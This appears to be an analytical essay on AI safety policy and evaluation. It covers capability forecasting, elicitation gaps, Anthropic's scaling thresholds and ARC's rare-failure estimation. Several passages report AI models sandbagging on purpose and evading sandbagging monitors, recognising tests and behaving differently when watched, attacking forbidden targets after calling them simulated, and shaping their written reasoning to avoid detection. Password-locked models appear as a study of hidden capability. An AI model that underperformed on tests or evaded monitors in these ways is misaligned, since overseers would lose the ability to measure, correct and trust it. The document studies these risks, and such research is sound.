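METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not query the internal research model, and OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their work. OpenAI had also switched off the protections it uses in public products, and it believes those protections would have flagged the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how those products behave, but it is better evidence about the risks of testing, because developers often remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability. OpenAI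 now says a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

### Where trends predicted capability

Many increases in capability have been fairly predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate, although OpenAI's 2023 technical report said that some abilities remained hard to predict. The steady growth of METR's time horizons is another example of predictable improvement.

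Even Mythos Preview is less surprising when compared with a trend. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to its index of hacking ability, starting in early 2025, and found the model about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Someone using the trend would have expected this level of ability before the end of 2026, but not in April. If a trigger is set at a quarter of the dangerous level and ability keeps growing at the latest pace, a jump as large as Mythos Preview's could use up all the warning the trigger gives.

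The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they already know about. Epoch found much less evidence of a jump in their ability to find new ones. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

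Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends partly on which models it is compared with. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes Ramez Naam's analysis of general capability, in which the model broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend across all companies. On that view, Anthropic had mostly caught up with OpenAI and moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes that the analysis is meaningful. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up at a time when models' hacking ability was already improving rapidly.

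A smooth trend in scores can also hide a sudden change in what people can do with a model. Wiblin makes this point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* about finding serious unknown flaws in important software, an ability that no good benchmark measures. If an attack becomes worthwhile only above a certain reliability or below a certain cost, steady progress can make it practical within a single release.

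Forecasters also have to keep correcting the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI had shortened this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new estimate. A developer with a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings away, would have expected 16 months of warning in November but only 9.4 in February, even if it had tested no new models of its own.

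## Tests that understate what a model can do

More frequent tests would catch a capability jump sooner, but only if each test brings out what the model can do. A model that fails a task with one set of prompts, tools and number of attempts may succeed with others, so a test score is a lower bound on ability. The score can also be too high, for example when the answers have leaked into the training data, but that error makes a developer more cautious. A developer that wants to keep relying on typical-case methods needs an upper bound, because it has to claim that nobody will get anything dangerous out of the model, however they use it.

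OpenAI describes its capability evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, which more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software around the model could raise. In biology evaluations, Astra refuses many questions about dangerous laboratory work, and refusals count as wrong answers, so OpenAI also recalculates the score as if Astra had answered every refused question correctly. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, moving it above the expert baseline of 80%. The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because it doesn't account for questions that Astra got wrong but would have got right with a better prompt or tool.

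### How testers bring out ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when used better. Developers usually start closing it by training a "helpful-only" version of the model to attempt whatever anyone asks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques for going further, including prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, tools such as a command line or internet access, and groups of copies that criticise one another's answers. AISI calls the work part science and part craft. It says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a team that succeeded with one model may have to start again with the next.

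Prompting takes the least effort of any step. A tester tries some wordings and keeps the best, but can't tell how much better an untried wording would have done.

The software around a model, known as a scaffold or harness, matters more for long tasks. It connects the model to its tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. In 2024 Meta published tests of how well language models could exploit software flaws, and gave the models very little help. Google's Project Naptime reran some of the tests with a debugger, a code interpreter and room to reason, and the success rate on one class of flaws rose from 5% to 100%. The models still couldn't hack well enough to be dangerous, but Meta's low scores had been poor evidence of that.

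A test can also understate what a model can do by allowing too few attempts. Ten attempts will probably miss an attack that works once in 200 tries, but a criminal who makes a thousand has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. When Google DeepMind recalculated its model's score on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Extra attempts help only people who can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has opened the server, but somebody with a thousand candidate recipes for a pathogen and one laboratory can't quickly tell which of them work.

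Fine-tuning is the most powerful way to bring out what a model can do because it changes the model itself. The tester trains the model on good examples of the dangerous task, or rewards it for succeeding, and then tests it on similar tasks. Good examples are expensive in fields such as virology, and outside testers often have no access to fine-tuning.

A model can score poorly because the test is flawed. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find the single working protein among five candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra, the more capable model overall, scored zero, while picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI had not told the models how many of the five worked, so Astra may in effect have been answering a different question. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some intermediate versions of the model had worked out how many proteins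 worked from the name of a software variable.

### Better harnesses after release

A developer can do all this well and its tests can still understate what a model will later do, because people keep improving harnesses after the model is released. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with a typical person.

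GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. As a result, Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The change required no training, and OpenAI published its results about three weeks after the official score.

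ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The adapted harness uses the memory features a developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
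|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The worse harness was more expensive at every level, so a tester could not have closed the gap by spending more. With the standard harness, Astra also did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. A tester who tried only those two settings might have concluded that reasoning didn't help.

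The gap persists in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figures of 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. ARC Prize sensibly keeps the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. But the adapted score is more relevant to a safety decision, since the adapted harness is closer to how people use OpenAI's models.

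Outsiders can produce such gains too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, a model with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games, and the public set appears to be easier, judging by Sol's 7.8% and 13.3%. But the gap between Sol's scores is far too small to explain a jump of 70 points. With this harness, a model that ARC Prize first listed in July apparently matched the best result of September.

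Puzzle games depend more on memory than most tasks do, so the gap may well be smaller in hacking or biology. AISI cites broader but older research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times would have. That range matches a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues, made before developers trained models to reason at length and when few models worked as agents. The ARC-AGI-3 results are much more recent but cover only one kind of task. A gain from better elicitation shortens the developer's warning time even if it comes after testing.

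### When elicitation bounds risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer would have to show to get a real upper bound. The basic method is to replace each person or model the developer does not trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, then measure what the stand-in can do.

To test for human misuse, the developer pays a red team to attack its system in place of real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more time and skill than the lone terrorists they represent. But they can't match everyone in the world who works on better harnesses, so their result holds only for current conditions, and the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating it is feasible while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

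A model's capabilities are harder to bound if it may perform worse in a test than in use. It may be averse to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training, or imitate what a human would write when it could do better. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. General helpful-only training should remove a habit that appears across many tasks, such as the aversion to harm. But it may not remove sandbagging that a model confines to a few strategically important tasks, so a developer that relies on prompting alone must argue separately that such sandbagging is unlikely.

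The developer could argue that the model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, by pointing out that it can't think of the strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it fails hard questions more often than easy ones, as an honest model would. The developer could also argue that sandbagging is hard to sustain. If the model holds back on only a few tasks, the low scores may stand out. If it holds back on many, engineers who are trying to improve it will probably train the behaviour away. This last argument is fairly strong for programming, where engineers know roughly what scores to expect. It is much weaker for an ability such as manipulating one's own internal activity to fool a detector, because nobody knows what score would be suspiciously low.

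A developer that can't rule out sandbagging can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. This works only if the model also sandbags on the training examples, since training can't correct behaviour that doesn't occur during it. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other models, and that task is one of the five used for testing, the training may leave the sandbagging intact.

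Training must also penalise the underperformance. If human raters cannot tell an excellent answer from a mediocre one, they will reward both. Human demonstrations may even teach the model a worse method than its own. On one benchmark of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and they might do worse if they copied the humans' approach. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying its best strategy, so training would never reward that strategy. Redwood Research thinks overseers could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

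Some researchers worry mainly that a model might deliberately interfere with its own training. Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary problems, such as having too few examples, and considers how well elicitation works a messy empirical question.

### The Elicitation Game

Elicitation is hard to test on a model that is really sandbagging, because nobody knows the model's true ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building models whose ability they knew. They trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Some models had an ordinary password lock. Others had a tougher one that used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing, in this case whenever the password is missing.

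The study compared several ways of recovering the ability. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes solved examples, and in prefilling, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Fine-tuning trains the model further. The tasks were programming problems and multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

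On the multiple-choice questions, many techniques worked against the ordinary lock, and combinations of techniques worked quite well against the tougher one. Steering was ineffective overall. The ability to solve the programming problems was much harder to recover. Against the tougher lock, only fine-tuning and a related method, training the model not to refuse, recovered it. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

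The likely reason is that prompting works only if someone finds an input that unlocks the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters that keep it locked. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt needs to unlock the model only briefly, but a program may be hundreds of words long, and the model can lock again at any of them. Redwood Research adds that "stop underperforming" is a simple lesson, which a model should learn from few examples, just as a few examples are enough to remove refusals.

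Fine-tuning may also teach the model something new, in which case the test overstates what the model could do before. That is acceptable for an upper bound, but it may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model. The experiment's locks were also artificial. A model that learned to sandbag during ordinary training might use some other mechanism, though Redwood Research thinks success against several different kinds of lock would be reasonably strong evidence. Experiments like this can also recover only abilities that somebody has already seen, because nobody can build a locked version of a model to test an ability that no tester has observed.

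### Models that recognise tests

Recent models often recognise tests, which they must do before they can sandbag selectively. Apollo Research found that, at the second-highest effort setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum effort. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported still more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages count only what the models wrote in their reasoning, so the models could have recognised tests more often.

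A model that recognises a test may do worse on it, try harder, or carry on as before. In tests of behaviour, recognising the test can make a model seem worse behaved than it is. For example, AISI was unsure whether Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were simulated. This possibility offers little reassurance, because other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

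When Redwood Research wrote its account, it thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Astra can do it, at least when instructed to. When OpenAI told it to underperform strategically, it could do so without being caught by monitors OpenAI had designed to detect sandbagging. Developers therefore have to argue that the model would not sandbag, since they can no longer claim that it is unable to.

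The best evidence for that claim has been the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and most of the evasion it observed came after it asked for it. So there is good evidence that models can sandbag undetected, but much less that they are inclined to.

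### How large the buffer should be

Developers could reply that they know this, elicit capabilities carefully, and leave a safety buffer for whatever they miss. Recent reports partly support this. OpenAI used helpful-only versions of Astra in its hardest biology tests and reported the higher score where the versions' scores differed. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the standard one 0.40, so refusals probably did not lower the standard version's score.

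Outside evaluators also get better access than they used to. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested a version with no biological safeguards and found no distinct step change in biological ability. It also found that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, which OpenAI corrected before release. But SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and Apollo had three days with Astra, while users have months and are far more numerous.

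A developer can also treat a model as having crossed a threshold before anyone proves that it has, as OpenAI did with Astra at the "High" level for biology. If the right safeguards are then in place, it no longer matters for that threshold whether the tests understated the model, but it still matters for the next level up. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a "Critical" threshold of 0.600. Whether that margin is safe depends on how much a better harness or more fine-tuning would raise the score. OpenAI warns that such changes could improve Astra's results but doesn't estimate by how much.

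Developers have sized buffers mainly for growth between tests. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test models each time effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew sixfold. Growth alone would then require a sixfold buffer. If elicitation after the test is equivalent to another 5- to 20-fold increase in effective compute, the buffer has to be 30- to 120-fold. These inputs are old, but any current estimate would also have to multiply the two factors.

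A developer could better estimate how much its tests understate a model's abilities by rerunning its older models with today's harnesses and publishing how far the scores rise. After a few generations, it would have a record of past elicitation gaps and could set a buffer larger than nearly all of them. This would probably work for improvements in tools, which tend to help many models at once, but it would not work for sandbagging, because a model that held back in the first test could do so again in the second.

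Even a small gap between a model's measured and actual ability can matter when the model is close to a threshold. OpenAI judged in September that Astra was below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it. If the September tests missed as much ability as OpenAI added over the next eleven weeks, Astra had already reached the threshold when it was released.

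## Ambiguous results and thresholds nobody declares crossed

People have to decide whether a test score means that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the timing model, this decision takes one month. In practice it can take far longer, and Anthropic has been unusually frank about why. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in September 2023, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, was stricter than ASL-2 and mainly addressed chemical and biological weapons.

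When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it admitted that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology, where its models passed most of its quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either, since a person with good answers about a pathogen may still be unable to grow it.

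Anthropic then supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests what people can do in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Suppose a trial takes nine months from recruitment to analysis. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 2.5 doublings, so the best models would be almost six times as capable as the one tested. If the trial found that the old model gave dangerous help, the newer ones almost certainly would too, but a reassuring result wouldn't show that the newer models were safe.

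Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. A company can't make that case very well if it isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous.

### The incentive not to declare

A developer has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would impose burdensome duties on it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a justification for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, crossing a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

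This incentive can matter even if nobody lies. When results are ambiguous, managers can ask for one more study, or decide that a threshold counts as uncrossed until somebody proves otherwise. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, c the cost of the safeguards, and h the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when p·h > c, or equivalently when p > c/h. If the harm is 50 times the cost, they are worth having when p exceeds 2%. But if the developer would bear only a twenty-fifth of the harm, they are worthwhile to the developer only when p exceeds 50%. In this illustrative case, the company and the public could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act.

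Williams and Freund do not accuse Anthropic of failing to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Outsiders would struggle to tell if any company had done so, because the written rules leave so much to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", and most companies said only that they "may consider" significant steps such as a pause. It was also unclear who had the final say. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

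California's law may even encourage vagueness, because a company that writes "as appropriate" in its framework is harder to fine than one that commits to a number. As Stelling and colleagues note, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

A developer can reduce the problem by acting unless it can rule out that a model has reached a given capability level, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Ambiguous results then count in favour of acting. This weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the developer still judges for itself whether it has ruled the level out.

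### How one threshold changed

Anthropic has several times rewritten its threshold for automated AI research, which was the one most closely tied to misalignment.

| Version | Threshold | What crossing it required of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | An "affirmative case" about misalignment |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Work towards the goals in a published safety roadmap |
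| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed risk reports |

The affirmative case was the closest the policy came to requiring worst-case assurance. It was a document that would identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with what had previously been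 the next level up.

Anthropic continued some of this work, though the timing looks bad. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. These reports cover some of what an affirmative case would. But Anthropic no longer has to show, at a defined point, that the risks are acceptable. Version 3.0 instead recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold, and Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation unilaterally. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

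The new threshold was just as hard to apply. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". "Two years of progress in one" could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress constant. The policy gives an example of the required pace. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective, because the gains multiply.

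### Less than two, or roughly two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, so the company had not crossed the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

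METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, judged on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed it. The range that METR later gave for the acceleration was far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

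Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

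The two statements are compatible, because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling. This improves timing, because benchmark trends show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished, and a developer that waits for them loses some of its warning. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and the company had METR withhold its forecasts for future models.

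The episode is weak evidence about the incentive. Anthropic declared the threshold met only after it had removed the most burdensome consequences of doing so, as Williams and Freund's account would predict. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks to investors. Any of these three factors could explain the declaration. Anthropic's policy page, which it updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current.

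### Safety levels without contents

Even promptly declaring a threshold crossed does little if nobody has decided what should follow. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until later, because it did not know what safeguards would suit models several generations away. Its original policy also committed it to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

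The most concrete part of ASL-4 was the security target of stopping even state-backed attackers from stealing a model. Williams and Freund write that the ASL-4 standards as a whole "were never clearly defined". If a model had crossed into ASL-4, its developer would have had to meet a standard that did not yet exist. In the timing model, the lead time would therefore have had to include both writing the standard and finding a way to meet it.

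Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models too rigid, and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. A list from 2023 would probably have omitted problems that researchers discovered later, so a company could have complied with every item while its model was still dangerous. Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the purpose of the policy. However, people can disagree about whether a developer's argument is strong enough. Anthropic would like independent bodies to judge this, but acknowledges that no well-established ones exist.

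### The ASL-3 activation

A developer can act without resolving the ambiguity, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, but it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was safely below that level of capability.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, the company could release a model with ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might have crossed one did not qualify, so Anthropic had to apply the stricter safeguards or withhold the model.

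Anthropic also had the safeguards nearly ready. It had published its plans in October 2024, seven months earlier. They included extra checks on users who needed exemptions, classifiers (separate AI models that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur), slower monitoring of past conversations, and a process for fixing new jailbreaks quickly. The planned security measures included requiring several people to approve access to the model's parameters. Anthropic later judged that the safeguards had placed a reasonable burden on the company.

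The activation was not perfect. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its explanation was plausible, since a jailbreak that gives thousands of users dangerous help is more likely to lead to a biological attack than theft by one of a few employees, but the change made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the company's report. Anthropic therefore raised its estimate of the risk, though not above "low".

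Anthropic could act early because it had a written standard, a method its engineers knew how to build, and a manageable burden. Worst-case assurance for alignment currently has none of these. Version 3.4 recommends a strong argument either that nobody has trained the model to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the model is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. It warns that a model at this level might have manipulated much of the evidence, but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Engineers could start building classifiers in 2024 because they knew what to block, whereas engineers preparing an argument about a model's goals would first have to work out what would count as one.

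A classifier is also comparatively easy to add and test. Developers can place it around a finished model, pay people to attack it, and retrain it when an attack succeeds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks of its biological classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was one of the plans tied to the AI research threshold, and it was ready a month before the company declared that threshold met. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research directions for addressing the risk that people lose control of a model. Nobody can judge whether a safeguard would be too burdensome while the method is still unknown.

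A developer that is unsure whether its model is misaligned therefore has no equivalent of ASL-3 to activate. It can use the model with the evidence it has, or hold it back. Anthropic partly took the second option on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a pause on general release does not by itself stop a company from using its models internally, where automated AI research takes place.

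## Worst-case methods and the years of research they still need

To use a model whose goals are in doubt, a developer would need an argument that the model will behave safely even on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers hope to get one by calculating a model's failure rate from its internal structure, by proving that its actions satisfy a written specification, or by training models to expose one another's errors. All three approaches have produced results, but none yet gives a worst-case guarantee for a large language model.

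### Calculating rare failures from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit headed by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen in a test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the underlying problem low-probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely specified distribution of prompts and a yes-or-no property of the model's output, a method should estimate the probability of that property, even if it is far too small to measure by sampling.

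For safety work, a "catastrophe detector" would define the property. It might be a group of AI models that investigates each output at length. The detector C returns 1 if the model's output M(x) on prompt x is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and the aim is to estimate the average of C(M(x)) over the distribution of prompts.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how understanding the structure of a model and its detector could reduce the sampling needed. Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. If each holds for one prompt in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Establishing this by sampling would take about 10^18 prompts, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.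 The smaller number is enough only if the analysis is right. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC would use the estimated probability of failure in training as well as in testing. One process would search for distributions of prompts on which this probability is high, while another would adjust the model to lower it. This resembles ordinary adversarial training, which can correct only failures that somebody has found, but ARC's version could in principle remove a failure that has never occurred.

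### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network reads 30 bits and outputs a number, and a simple analysis of its structure predicts an average output of zero. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^30, or about one in ten million, because it uses the 100 known outputs and keeps the prediction of zero for the rest. It can rise to 1 only if the estimator is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

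Under a worst-case standard, a long record of good behaviour would provide almost no assurance unless something in the model's structure explained it. This standard would be odd for most software, but it suits a model that may behave well only during tests.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates need never be worse than sampling. The average of N random samples has a mean squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of a single output. With N = 1/ε² samples, the error is ε²·Var. According to the principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the network's parameters has an explanation not much longer than the parameters themselves, such that the two together achieve

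mean squared error ≤ ε²·Var

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The error is an average over randomly chosen questions about the network. Otherwise the "explanation" could simply state the answer to the one question that anybody was going to ask.

ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would process them instead. The method also needs a way to find the explanations, so ARC further conjectures that a second algorithm could build them alongside training, using about as much computing as the training itself. That would double the computing needed, a 100% alignment tax, which ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

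Sampling misses rare catastrophes, so an estimator that only matches it would not make anyone safer. ARC hopes an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have much more structure to exploit.

### Results so far

The clearest success is on small, untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of such networks without running them. The method starts with the means, variances and covariances of the inputs, along with higher-order "cumulants", which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, and the mean at the final layer is the estimate.

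Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling when the target error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

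The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues made the network's last step a threshold that the network seldom crossed, and gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 random samples would take. Taking that many samples is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% at a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

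A network with four hidden layers of this width has about 330,000 weights, compared with up to trillions in a language model. Extending the method to trained networks may be a bigger problem than size. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random networks and training makes a network less random. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, extending the method to trained networks, should be much harder.

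Results on language models are less encouraging. In 2024 Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity beat plain sampling. But they lost to importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare word and then corrects for having searched. This is bad news for safety, because extrapolation is closer to ARC's aim and a search would miss a well-hidden trigger.

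*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent, and its estimates can be biased when they are not. The rare event is still only the output of a single word, which is much easier to define than a catastrophe.

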